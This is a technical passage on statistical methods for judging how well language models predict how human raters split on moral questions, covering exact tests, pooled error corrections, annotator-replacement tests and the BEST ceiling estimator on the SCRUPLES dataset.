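The exact binomial test assumes that the predicted share is the true population share and uses the binomial formula to calculate the probability of every possible vote. The p-value is the total probability of the observed vote and all votes that are no more likely. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less rejects the prediction. For the 5–0 vote and a prediction of 50%, the p-value is 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625. No vote by five raters is more extreme, so five votes can never reject that prediction at the 5% level, even if the whole population is unanimous.

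Larger panels can reject a 50% prediction, but often don't. The table shows the smallest majority needed to reject it and how often a random panel produces such a majority.

| Raters | Smallest majority that rejects 50% | Chance of rejecting if the population splits 60/40 | Chance of rejecting if it splits 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 6–0 | 5% | 26% |
| 10 | 9–1 | 5% | 38% |
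| 20 | 15–5 | 13% | 80% |
| 100 | 61–39 | 46% | over 99.9% |

With ten raters and a population that splits 80/20, the test misses a 30-point error 62% of the time.

The test also rejects models that put nearly all their probability on one verdict much more easily than models that give intermediate probabilities, even when both are equally far from the population split. With five raters, a prediction of 70% "wrong" is not rejected if at least two people say "wrong", even if all five do (p = 0.33). A 3–2 vote for "wrong" rejects a prediction of 95% (p = 0.02), and a single dissenting vote rejects a prediction of 100%.

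Questions with three or more verdicts need the multinomial version. *A Simple Algorithm for Exact Multinomial Tests* (2020) describes several ways to rank outcomes by how badly they fit the prediction, including Pearson's chi-square and the probability of the outcome itself. All approach the same chi-square distribution as the number of votes grows, but five votes are far too few for that approximation. The exact calculation is easy because five raters and three verdicts allow only 21 possible vote counts. If a model predicts three equally popular verdicts, a unanimous vote gives p = 0.012 and a 4–1 vote gives p = 0.14, so only a unanimous vote would reject the model.

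Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't show that the model matches the population. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the population share runs from 15% to 95% after a 3–2 vote, and from 48% to 100% after a 5–0 vote. If a paper reports "no significant difference" on most of its items, the reason may only be that its panels were small.

### Pooling the evidence from many items

The corrected squared gap, which subtracts the estimated sampling variance, equals an average over pairs of raters. A rater's deviation is their score (1 for "wrong", 0 for "acceptable") minus the model's predicted share of "wrong" answers, and each pair contributes the product of its two deviations. If the prediction is right, this product averages zero. If the population share differs from the prediction, both raters tend to deviate in the same direction, and the product averages the true squared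 gap. Each pair gives a very noisy estimate, but a few hundred items with five raters each supply thousands of pairs.

The table covers 400 items, each judged by five different raters, and a model that predicts 70% "wrong" on every item. It gives the expected number of items with each vote count in three cases. In the first, the population splits 70/30 on every item, so the model is an oracle. In the second, it splits 60/40 on half of the items and 80/20 on the other half, so the model is off by 10 points everywhere. In the third, the model is right on 300 items, and the population splits 50/50 on 50 of the others and 90/10 on the remaining 50.

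| Votes for "wrong" | p-value for the item | Corrected squared gap | Model right on all 400 | Off by 10 points on all 400 | Off by 20 points on 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 67 | 81 | 82 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.03 | 144 | 134 | 132 |
| 3 | 0.64 | −0.05 | 123 | 110 | 112 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 53 | 56 | 56 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 11 | 17 | 16 |
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.49 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average squared gap | | | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
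| Average after correction | | | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Testing the items one by one barely distinguishes a perfect model from one that is wrong on all 400 items, since the test rejects about 12 items in the first case and about 19 in the second. The pooled excess does much better. When the model is wrong on every item, the excess averages 0.010 with a standard error of 0.0038, so a typical 95% interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.017. The square roots of these limits are 5 and 13 percentage points. A one-sided test would detect an excess above zero in nearly nine out of ten such datasets.

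This works even though each item has few votes. *Testing homogeneity of proportions from sparse binomial data* (2017) studies a closely related test of whether many groups share one proportion, and shows that its statistic approaches a normal distribution as the number of groups grows, even if the groups stay small. *Testing Random Effects for Binomial Data* (2025) removes the bias from the classic version of this test, Cochran's chi-square, by estimating the square of a population share as the share of rater pairs who both chose the verdict. After a 4–1 vote, that is 6 pairs out of 10, or 0.60, while squaring the observed share gives 0.64. Researchers can use such a test before they evaluate any model to check whether the items in a dataset differ detectably in how people split.

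If a model always errs in the same direction, comparing its average prediction with the average vote share will detect this with far fewer items than testing the squared gap. In the second and third cases above, the errors cancel and both averages are 70%, so only the squared gap can detect them.

For a fixed number of votes, more raters per item usually make the estimate more precise. In the second case, 2,000 votes give a standard error of 0.0068 with two raters on each of 1,000 items, 0.0038 with five on 400, and 0.0029 with ten on 200. This agrees with Homan and colleagues' advice to spend more of the budget on raters. The gain is smaller when the model's errors vary a lot between items, because a small set of items may then be unrepresentative.

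The interval assumes that votes on different items are independent, which is reasonable when each item has its own raters. But if the same five people judge all 400 items, their personal leanings make votes correlated across items, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

Pooling also lets researchers support the claim that a model is close to the population. They can choose the largest average gap they would tolerate and check whether the upper end of the interval lies below it. In the first case, the 95% upper limit for the oracle's excess is typically about 0.0055, which corresponds to a gap of about 7 points. So even for a perfect model, researchers could only show with this dataset that the typical error is below about 7 points.

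### Why the mismatched items can't be counted

The last two columns of the table differ by at most about two items for any vote count, while chance alone moves the larger item counts by eight or more. Yet the model is wrong on all 400 items in one case and on only 100 in the other. With five votes per item, we can estimate the average squared gap, but we can barely distinguish many small errors from fewer large ones.

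Looking at which items were rejected doesn't help, because in the third case the model is exactly right on about half of the 19 rejected items. The test rejects about 9 of the 100 mismatched items, and nearly all of those 9 split the population 50/50. It almost never rejects an item that splits 90/10, because the panels for such items mostly vote 5–0 or 4–1, and neither vote is unusual under a 70% prediction.

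Meinshausen and Rice (2006), in *Estimating the proportion of false null hypotheses*, give a lower bound on the proportion of hypotheses in a large collection that are false, without identifying which ones. True hypotheses produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a surplus of small p-values, beyond what chance would explain, indicates false hypotheses. The size of this surplus gives the bound. *Higher criticism* (2014) finds in simulations that this bound and a competing one can both be zero when the individual signals are weak. Signals from panels of five on moral questions are weak, so in the second case above the bound would usually be at or near zero, although the model is wrong on every item.

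The number of mismatched items is also a questionable target. No model predicts a population share exactly, so with enough raters every item would count as mismatched. The amount by which the mismatch exceeds chance, reported with an uncertainty interval, is more informative and easier to estimate.

Converting that size into a number of people makes it easier to grasp. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 language models label sentence pairs that 100 people had labeled, and calculated the share of models that chose each label. The squared error of m random people's votes is J/m on average, where J is the average of one minus the sum of the squared human shares. Setting J/m equal to the models' error and solving for m gives the number of people whose votes would be equally accurate. On three tasks, the 32 models were as accurate as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people.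 Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7, because the models share many of their errors.

Noise in the human shares matters little to this calculation with 100 votes per item but dominates it with five. The model in the second case above is worth 20 raters after correction (0.20/0.010), with an interval from about 11 to 77. Without correction, it seems to be worth 4, and an oracle would seem to be worth exactly 5, because its only apparent error is the panel's.

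*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) uses a similar unit for simulated surveys. It looks for the number of simulated answers that gives trustworthy confidence intervals for the real population. Generating more answers than that narrows the interval without bringing it closer to the truth. For yes-or-no questions, the paper interprets this number as how many real people the model can stand in for.

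### Comparing the model with another person

Another approach is to test whether a model agrees with the raters as well as one more rater would. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose such a test for researchers who want to replace some of their raters with a model. It works as follows:

1. Set one rater aside. On each item, compute the share of the remaining raters who gave the same answer as the model, and the share who gave the same answer as the excluded rater.
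2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the excluded rater's, and how often the reverse is true. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's rate exceeds the rater's rate minus a margin ε, which allows for the model being cheaper. The paper suggests 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every rater and correct for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

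The paper simulated items with four possible labels, one of them correct, where people and the model each gave a random label with some probability. When both were equally noisy, the model passed with a margin of ε = 0.2 on fewer than 50 items, but it did not pass with margins below 0.1. With no margin, it passed only when it was much less noisy than the people. Across ten real datasets, nearly every model passed with ε above 0.3 and nearly all failed with ε below 0.05.

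The test rewards giving the most popular answer, and the paper proves that a model that always gives the raters' majority verdict never does worse than the excluded rater. The table compares two models on an item that splits the population 70/30 and has five raters. One model always answers "wrong", and the other answers "wrong" at random 70% of the time.

| Model's answers | True squared gap from the population | Model at least as close to the other raters as the excluded rater | Excluded rater at least as close as the model |
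|---|---|---|---|
| Always "wrong" | 0.09 | 97% | 80% |
| "Wrong" 70% of the time | 0 | 85% | 85% |

The first model omits the minority view entirely and easily does better than the excluded rater. The second reproduces the population split exactly but only ties with the excluded rater, so it passes because of the margin.

Lopsided answers make this worse. In one dataset of ratings of text summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. The model that scored best on this aspect, Mistral-7B, also gave the top score most of the time, but across all aspects its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.12. The paper proposes giving rarer labels more weight to correct for this, and warns that subjective tasks need different methods because disagreement there is informative.

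Other researchers have stretched the test to data with few raters or few judgments per rater. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a study of how language models represent concepts internally, had three people label 29 samples, and they agreed perfectly. A model passed the test, and the paper called it "statistically indistinguishable" from the people. But when people agree perfectly, a model can at best tie with them, so the pass showed only that its shortfall was within the margin. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 raters who each judged only ten pairs of texts, too few to test the model against each person, so it instead used the average rate at which the model matched or beat the excluded rater.

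### The AltRA-Test

In many moral datasets, a large pool of raters each judge a few items. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version of the test that doesn't require knowing who gave which vote. It resamples the items with replacement and draws three human votes for each. It then swaps one of the three for the model's answer and computes agreement before and after the swap, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. The test repeats this hundreds of times, and the model passes if agreement falls by less than the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

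The margin depends on how much people disagree. By default it is 10% of one minus the human agreement. If people agree at 0.38, replacing one of them can lower agreement by up to 0.062 without exceeding the margin.

Omar and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data in which they controlled how noisy the people and the model were. With four possible labels and 200 items, it accepted 98% of models that were better than the people and about 1% of models that were worse. With four labels and 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better models. With only two labels and 200 items, it accepted 82% of them, so yes-or-no moral verdicts need larger datasets. The procedure was wrong less often than the original test when both could be applied. On real data, the two tests gave the same result in 68 of 94 comparisons.

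The test is unreliable when human agreement is very low. In the simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when agreement was above 0.1, but it passed 6–12% of the time when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62–92% of the time when it was below 0.05. The paper therefore recommends using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Many sets of divisive questions would have lower agreement than that. For yes-or-no verdicts, alpha is essentially the reliability of a single rater, which is 1/(1 + a + b) in the beta-binomial model. The set of contested questions described earlier, with a and b of about 5, would have an alpha of 0.09.

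Like its predecessor, the test favors models that agree with the majority. In simulations with two groups of raters with different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, even when it was somewhat noisier than the raters. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed unless the groups were close in size. Researchers can check for this by running the test within each group. On a dataset of judgments about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups.

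Replacing a person with a model that always gives the popular answer also tends to raise agreement. On the 70/30 item, two random people agree 58% of the time, while a person agrees 70% of the time with a model that always answers "wrong". On the *SCRUPLES* stories, replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.38 to 0.45. This is an improvement for researchers who need one reliable label per item, but for those who study how people disagree, it may mean that the model is more uniform than the people it replaces.

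Omar and colleagues propose a stricter variant for this purpose, in which the model fails if it raises or lowers agreement by more than the margin. It needs much more data. With a slightly wider margin, a simulated model exactly as noisy as the people passed only 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300.

Even this variant doesn't test whether a model can predict the population split. It uses a single answer per item, so a prediction of "70% wrong, 30% acceptable" has to be reduced to one verdict. Similar overall agreement can also hide large errors on individual items, if the model's answers vary too little on some and too much on others. The paper leaves a comparison of whole distributions to future work.

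## Estimating the best achievable score with a Dirichlet model

Researchers can remove sampling noise from squared error without assuming anything about how opinion varies between questions. Cross-entropy, accuracy and F1 have no such exact correction for small panels, so researchers need a model of the population splits to estimate what an oracle would score on them. A common choice is the Dirichlet-multinomial model, which uses the votes on all the questions to interpret the votes on each one.

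### Prior, votes and updated estimate

With two verdicts, this is the beta-binomial model from the discussion of correlations. It first gives each item a population share p from a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

Each item has a share p of raters who would choose the first verdict. The prior for p, which describes what we expect of an item before seeing its votes, is a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The n raters vote independently, each choosing the first verdict with probability p. The average share is a/(a + b), and items are more alike when a + b is larger. When a + b is small, most items are close to unanimous for one verdict or the other.

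If k of the n raters choose the first verdict, the probability of that vote is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying it by the prior adds the exponents:

pᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

The posterior is another beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k. Updating the prior adds the votes to its parameters, as if a + b imaginary people had voted before the real ones. With K verdicts, the Dirichlet distribution has one parameter per verdict, α₁ to α_K, and each verdict's votes are added to its parameter. *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (2023) works through the algebra for three verdicts.

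The average of the updated distribution is the new estimate of the item's population share:

(a + k)/(a + b + n) = w · k/n + (1 − w) · a/(a + b), where w = n/(n + a + b)

The estimate is a weighted average of the item's vote split and the average split across items, with weight w on the item's votes. This pull toward the average is called shrinkage. It is strongest for noisy panels because w equals the reliability of the panel's vote shares.

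The table shows what a 5–0 vote for "wrong" implies under two priors.

| | Population splits spread evenly (a = b = 1) | Contested questions only (a = b = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the five votes | 71% | 33% |
| Updated estimate of the share who would answer "wrong" | 86% | 67% |
| Chance that more than 20% of the population disagrees | 26% | 87% |

Under the first prior, items on which most people agree are common, so a unanimous vote usually reflects real agreement in the population. Under the second, few items are close to unanimous, so a 5–0 vote is mostly due to chance.

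Some researchers choose the prior in advance. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, rescored classifiers on 1,200 items with three to six raters each. When k of n raters chose a label, it estimated that label's probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2), which follows from the evenly spread prior. A unanimous vote therefore gives an estimate of 80% with three raters and 87.5% with six.

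Empirical Bayes fits the prior to the data instead. Averaging over every possible population split gives the probability of an item's votes under a given prior:

P(votes) = n!/(Π Yⱼ!) · Γ(A)/Γ(A + n) · Π Γ(αⱼ + Yⱼ)/Γ(αⱼ)

Here Yⱼ is the number of votes for verdict j, A is the sum of the α's, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Maximum likelihood picks the α's that make the observed votes on all the items most probable. With five raters, an evenly spread prior implies that 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes (in either direction) each make up a third of the items, while the contested prior implies 13%, 35% and 52%. We can therefore use the mix of votes in a dataset to judge which prior fits. Items with a single vote don't help to estimate A, because the probability that the vote is for verdict j is αⱼ/A, which doesn't change when all the α's are scaled by the same factor.

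### The *SCRUPLES* data

Lourie and colleagues developed their estimator for *SCRUPLES*. The larger of its two parts contains 32,766 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Readers reply with one of five verdicts. Among the stories used for development, 54% of verdicts blamed the other person, 30% blamed the author, 9% blamed nobody, 5% blamed everybody and 2% asked for more information.

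The stories received 626,714 verdicts between November 2018 and April 2019. The median story received only eight, but a few received thousands, which raised the mean to 19. A story about closing the door in a salesman's face received seven verdicts, all against the salesman. Verdicts on another, about keeping quiet while a friend cheated on his wife, split 7–8.

A program extracted the verdicts by matching abbreviations and phrases in the comments. Its F1 averaged 0.92 over the five verdicts on a sample that Lourie and colleagues had labeled by hand. Some apparent disagreement therefore comes from misread comments, and the estimator can't separate these errors from real disagreement.

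The other part consists of 10,000 pairs of actions taken from the stories' titles. The researchers collected five extra verdicts on each development and test pair to measure human performance. For one pair, three workers thought it less ethical to expel a man from a hobby group over his concealed gun, and two thought it less ethical to press a date to try new foods. With a uniform prior, this 3–2 vote gives an estimate that 57% of people would side with the majority.

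### How BEST works

For cross-entropy, the oracle predicts the population split. For accuracy and F1, it has to predict a single verdict, so it picks the most popular one. Lourie and colleagues point out that this choice isn't optimal for every measure. Their F1 is a macro average, which weights all five verdicts equally, so a predictor that sometimes guessed a rare verdict might score higher than this oracle.

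BEST, short for Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus, estimates the oracle's score as follows:

1. Fit the prior to the votes on all items by maximum likelihood.
2. Add each item's votes to the fitted α's to get its updated distribution.
3. Draw one split per item from these distributions, treat the draws as the oracle's predictions, and score them against the actual votes.
4. Repeat this 2,000 to 10,000 times and average the scores.

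For cross-entropy over M items, this amounts to

BEST = −(1/M) Σᵢ E[ Σⱼ (Yᵢⱼ/Nᵢ) ln pᵢⱼ ]

where Yᵢⱼ is the number of the Nᵢ votes on item i that went to verdict j, and E is the average over the item's updated distribution. No random draws are necessary here, because the average of ln pᵢⱼ is ψ(αⱼ + Yᵢⱼ) − ψ(A + Nᵢ), where ψ is the digamma function, a standard function in statistical software. The next table gives the result for single items with five votes.

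| Vote | Expected oracle loss, a = b = 1 | Expected oracle loss, a = b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.167 | 0.423 |
| 4–1 | 0.583 | 0.621 |
| 3–2 | 0.750 | 0.716 |
| Average if the three votes are equally common | 0.500 | 0.586 |

When population splits are spread evenly, the three kinds of vote are equally common and an oracle's true average cross-entropy is exactly 0.5. BEST recovers this value with the matching prior but overstates it by 17% with the contested prior on the same votes, so its accuracy depends on the fitted prior.

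### The three simulations

Lourie and colleagues tested BEST on artificial data where they knew the oracle's true score. In one simulation they imitated the story data, using a Dirichlet prior fitted to the real votes. In another they gave every item only three votes, as many datasets do. In the last they drew the population splits from a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, which violates the estimator's main assumption. The table shows the estimation error as a percentage of the true score.

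| Simulation | Accuracy | F1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the stories | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Three votes per item | 1.1% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Mixture as the true prior | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

These errors are small. An error of 1.1% in the estimated cross-entropy for the test stories, 0.742, is 0.008. A wrong prior has little effect when each item has many votes. But the hardest case is a wrong prior combined with very few votes, and Lourie and colleagues don't report a simulation designed to combine the two.

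### What the 2020 scores showed

The best models at the time were versions of the language models BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) that Lourie and colleagues trained on the *SCRUPLES* votes. The table gives the models' test results.

| Data and measure | People | Best model | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, F1 (higher is better) | 0.804 | 0.783 | 0.846 |
| Pairs, cross-entropy (lower is better) | – | 0.566 | 0.498 |
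| Stories, F1 | 0.490 | 0.305 | 0.707 |
| Stories, cross-entropy | – | 1.030 | 0.742 |

People have no cross-entropy score because each person gave a verdict and not a predicted split.

The scores for the pairs look almost exactly like what evenly spread population splits would produce, so the fitted prior was probably close to a = b = 1. With evenly spread splits, an oracle's cross-entropy is 0.500 and its choice matches the majority of five raters 84.4% of the time. Even splits also allow a rough check against votes that BEST didn't use, because they imply that the majority verdicts of two separate panels of five should agree on 78% of pairs. The published human F1 is 0.804, which is close, assuming it comes from the majority of the five extra raters.

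Sampling error can't explain the gap between the model and BEST, because the oracle is scored on the same noisy votes. On the pairs, the gap of 0.068 estimates the average KL divergence from the population split to the model's prediction. Predicting 68% on an item that splits the population 50/50 would give an error of about that size.

Sampling error explains much of RoBERTa's mismatch with the votes. If 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes are equally common, the votes' own entropy averages 0.391. Subtracting this from the cross-entropy leaves a KL divergence from the votes of 0.175 for RoBERTa and 0.107 for the oracle. So about 60% of RoBERTa's apparent divergence on the pairs would remain even if its predictions were perfect.

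The models did much worse on the stories. A predictor that gave every story the forum's overall verdict frequencies would score about 1.13, and the best model covered about a quarter of the distance from that score to BEST. On the pairs, the best model covered about two thirds of the distance from a constant 50/50 guess (0.693) to BEST. Lourie and colleagues suspected that the models struggled to follow complicated narratives, not to make basic ethical judgments. That is plausible, but these scores aren't enough to confirm it, because the two tasks differ in other ways. The stories have five verdicts instead of two, and their votes come from a different group of people. The models also probably missed the ends of the longer stories, because they could read only 512 tokens (pieces of words) and the stories average about 410 tokens by a coarser count.

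### Where BEST can go wrong

BEST uses each vote twice, once to estimate the population split and once to score the oracle. Inoshita considers this circular and divides the raters to avoid it.

Using the same votes twice does not bias BEST if the prior is right. Given an item's votes, the split that BEST draws then has the same distribution as the true split, so its average score against those votes is the same too. This is why the evenly spread prior gave exactly 0.5 above. If the prior gives the votes too much weight, the drawn splits follow chance variation in the panel's votes. With a and b almost zero, the same votes give 0.467, and the oracle looks 7% better than it is. Splitting the raters limits this problem but leaves fewer votes for each task.

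A single Dirichlet distribution can also have the wrong shape. It can't represent a dataset that combines near-unanimous items with evenly split ones, so Inoshita uses a mixture of several. Suppose each item has five raters, and the population is unanimous on half the items and split 50/50 on the other half. The oracle's true cross-entropy is 0.347 (half of ln 2). With a single distribution, the best-fitting beta prior has a and b of about 0.46, and BEST is 0.378, which is 9% too high. Models would then look closer to the ceiling than they are.

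Researchers can often catch this by comparing the observed votes with those the fitted prior predicts. In this example, the prior predicts 4–1 splits on 26% of items and 3–2 splits on 22%, but the true figures are 16% and 31%. A few hundred items would be enough to notice the difference. The prior can still be wrong when the predicted and observed votes agree, because five raters can produce only six different counts and many priors fit the same six frequencies.

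The estimator also assumes that votes are independent and that the number of votes on an item is unrelated to how people judge it. Both assumptions are doubtful for the Reddit stories, because readers can see other comments (although the reply form comes before them on the page) and outrageous stories may attract more replies. If readers copy one another, votes look more unanimous than people's private opinions. The fitted prior then puts too much weight on lopsided items, so the oracle's estimated cross-entropy is too low and the estimated gap between the oracle and the models is too wide.

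A ceiling applies only to a particular measure and group of raters. On an item that splits the population 70/30, an oracle matches one random rater 70% of the time and the majority of five raters 84% of the time, and its cross-entropy is 0.611. Inoshita therefore defines separate ceilings for predicting a single random rater, the majority vote and the full split. Each ceiling also depends on the instructions, the context and the list of possible answers. For *SCRUPLES*, the target is therefore 0.498 for predicting how screened Mechanical Turk workers judge random pairs, and 0.742 for predicting the judgments of one forum's readers.

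### Newer models on the same data

Later studies have tested newer models on *SCRUPLES*, but few of their scores can be compared with BEST. Accuracy on the pairs is the closest match, because the two answers are almost equally common and accuracy is therefore nearly the same as F1. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments, chose correctly on 77.8% of the pairs, about the same as the earlier RoBERTa model's 0.783. Both are below the 0.846 of BEST. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored between 52.6% and 55.0% in the same study, while always giving the more common answer would score 51.8%.

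*Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) measured cross-entropy on the pairs using each model's next-word probabilities. GPT-4o scored 0.669, and three smaller models scored between 0.684 and 0.700 after fine-tuning. None did much better than the 0.693 that a constant 50/50 prediction would score, while RoBERTa did much better, at 0.566.

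Much of the difference probably comes from overconfidence. GPT-4o usually put about 90% on one answer regardless of the pair. Lourie and colleagues adjusted all their models by temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant fitted on separate data so that the model's confidence better matches the votes. Senthilkumar and colleagues don't report doing this. They also reduced the stories to two verdicts, so their story scores of 0.60 to 0.67 can't be compared with 0.742, the estimate for five verdicts.

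*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani et al., 2026) kept all five verdicts and tested ten prompt styles on four models. With its best prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 matched the stories' labels 65.6% of the time, while GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 59% to 60%. Gemini's accuracy ranged from 15% to 60% depending on the prompt.

Claude's F1 of 0.680 can't be compared directly with BEST's 0.707, because Thomas and colleagues weight each verdict's F1 by how common the verdict is, while Lourie and colleagues weight all five equally. Models usually do worse on rare verdicts, so weighted F1 tends to be higher. A fair comparison would need the oracle's weighted F1 on the same test stories.

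All four models date from 2025, and stronger ones are now available. Omar and colleagues found that agreement on the stories rose when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one rater, which suggests that newer models are good at naming the popular verdict. This result doesn't show how well they predict the size of the minority. To measure that, researchers would need to ask a current model to forecast the full split, calibrate its forecasts on the development stories, and compare its cross-entropy with BEST on the same votes.

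### A training loss that separates two kinds of uncertainty

Lourie and colleagues also used the Dirichlet-multinomial model to train their classifiers. Classifiers usually end in a softmax layer, which turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. A softmax output of 50% could mean either a confident prediction that people divide evenly on the item, or a prediction that nearly everyone agrees, with either answer equally likely to be the majority view.

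Their alternative treats the exponentials of the raw scores as the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, so the model predicts a range of possible population splits for each item. The average predicted share, αⱼ/A, is the softmax probability. The sum of the parameters, A, adds information about the model's certainty, because a larger A means a narrower range of predicted splits. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this distribution gives to the item's votes, computed with the same formula that fits the prior in BEST. The table shows this loss for two predictions that both average 50%.

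| Model's prediction | Loss on a 5–0 vote | Loss on a 3–2 vote |
|---|---|---|
| α = (50, 50): people divide almost evenly | 3.37 | 1.18 |
| α = (0.5, 0.5): people mostly agree, direction unknown | 1.40 | 2.14 |

Ordinary cross-entropy gives 0.693 in all four cases. It depends only on the average predicted share, so multiplying all the α's by the same number leaves it unchanged. Training on it therefore can't give the model a useful A. *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) makes the same point about a model trained on video clips of faces with ten votes each.

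A small A can mean that the model doesn't understand an item, but *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* lists other causes, such as poor-quality clips, a badly fitting model and the small number of votes. It concludes that A is a useful signal of uncertainty but not an unbiased measure of how much people disagree. The method also needs at least two votes on some items, for the same reason that single votes can't determine the A of a prior.

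*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) distinguishes real differences between raters from inconsistency within each rater, who might answer differently on another day. If each rater judges an item only once, no choice of loss can separate the two. Researchers would have to ask the same people again.

On *SCRUPLES*, the new loss helped about as much as a simpler change. Lourie and colleagues trained RoBERTa in four ways and compared cross-entropy on the development data:

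| Training target | Stories | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict only | 1.043 | 0.578 |
| Vote shares | 1.027 | 0.570 |
| Each vote as a separate example | 1.045 | 0.570 |
| Dirichlet-multinomial loss | 1.027 | 0.570 |

The gain over majority verdicts came from using all the votes, and plain vote shares did just as well. Treating every vote as a separate example did badly on the stories, probably because the few stories with thousands of votes dominated training. This comparison couldn't show any benefit from A, because cross-entropy scores only the average predicted share. Testing the model's uncertainty estimates would require scoring its predicted distribution of votes on new items.

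The Dirichlet-multinomial loss also depends on how many votes each item has. Senthilkumar and colleagues found losses of 3.5 to 4.7 on the pairs and 10.9 to 12.9 on the stories before fine-tuning, and concluded that the models were poorly calibrated for complex narratives. But on items with two possible verdicts, a model that treated every split of the votes as equally likely would have a loss of 1.79 with five votes and 3.18 with 23 votes, which is about the average number for the test stories. Some of the difference between the two parts of the dataset is therefore due to the number of votes. A fair comparison would subtract the loss of BEST's fitted prior on the same votes.

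## How much the estimated ceiling depends on the estimator

BEST and similar estimates assume a shape for the distribution of population splits across items. Five votes per item are too few to determine whether that shape is right, however many items a dataset has.

### What five votes determine

The binomial probability of k votes out of n is a polynomial of degree n in p, the item's population split. The share of items that get k votes therefore depends only on the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ across the items, which are the first n moments of the distribution of population splits. Two distributions with the same first n moments produce the same mix of votes.

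This problem first arose in educational testing. Lord (1965), in *A Strong True-Score Theory, with Applications*, modeled the relation between exam scores and true scores, where a true score is the share of all such questions that an examinee would answer correctly. Examinees correspond to moral questions, and test questions correspond to raters. One use of the model was to predict scores on a longer test, which is like predicting the votes of a larger panel. The model assumed that true scores follow a beta distribution between two adjustable limits. Hanson (1991), in *Method of Moments Estimates for the Four-Parameter Beta Compound Binomial Model*, shows how to fit its four parameters from the first four moments.

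Lord (1967), in *Estimating True-Score Distributions in Psychological Testing*, then dropped the beta assumption and showed that the scores alone can't identify the true-score distribution, "even given an infinite number of observations". He assumed instead that the distribution is smooth. Tests typically had more than 15 questions, and two smooth distributions that agree on that many moments can differ only a little, but five votes are too few for this argument. Lord also tried fitting the scores exactly, but for 3,135 people who took a 15-question test, the solution swung wildly up and down, and such solutions usually contain negative frequencies.

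The table shows three distributions with the same first five moments. With five raters, all three make the six possible counts equally common.

| Population splits across items | Average minority share | Average entropy (nats) | Oracle matches the majority of five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 100% | 0.250 | 0.500 | 84% |
| Three groups: 28% of items at 11%, 44% at 50%, 28% at 89% | 0.285 | 0.504 | 77% |
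| Four groups: 8% of items at 0%, 42% at 28%, 42% at 72%, 8% at 100% | 0.230 | 0.491 | 89% |

No distribution that fits these votes has a minority share or entropy outside the range between the three-group and four-group distributions. The votes therefore determine the oracle's cross-entropy to within about 3%, but leave its accuracy against a five-person majority uncertain by 12 points or more. The oracle's squared error is 0.033 in all three cases, because it depends only on the first two moments. If three raters produced each possible count equally often, the minority share could be anywhere from 0.211 to 0.333 and entropy from 0.462 to 0.516.

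### How well the distribution can be recovered

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, estimate each moment without bias. For the k-th moment, they calculate, for each item, the share of all groups of k raters in which everyone chose the verdict, then average these shares over the items. A 4–1 vote for the verdict contributes 0.6 to the second moment, 0.4 to the third, 0.2 to the fourth and 0 to the fifth. They then search numerically for a distribution whose moments match these estimates.

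The error here is the earth mover's distance, which is the average gap between the true and estimated shares after each set is sorted. If researchers use the raw vote shares, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of raters per item, and adding items doesn't help. Matching moments improves the rate to 1/n when there are enough items. No method can guarantee an error below 1/(4n), which is 0.05 with five raters and 0.025 with ten. The three-group and four-group distributions above are 0.18 apart, so any estimate from five votes is at least 0.09 away from one of them.

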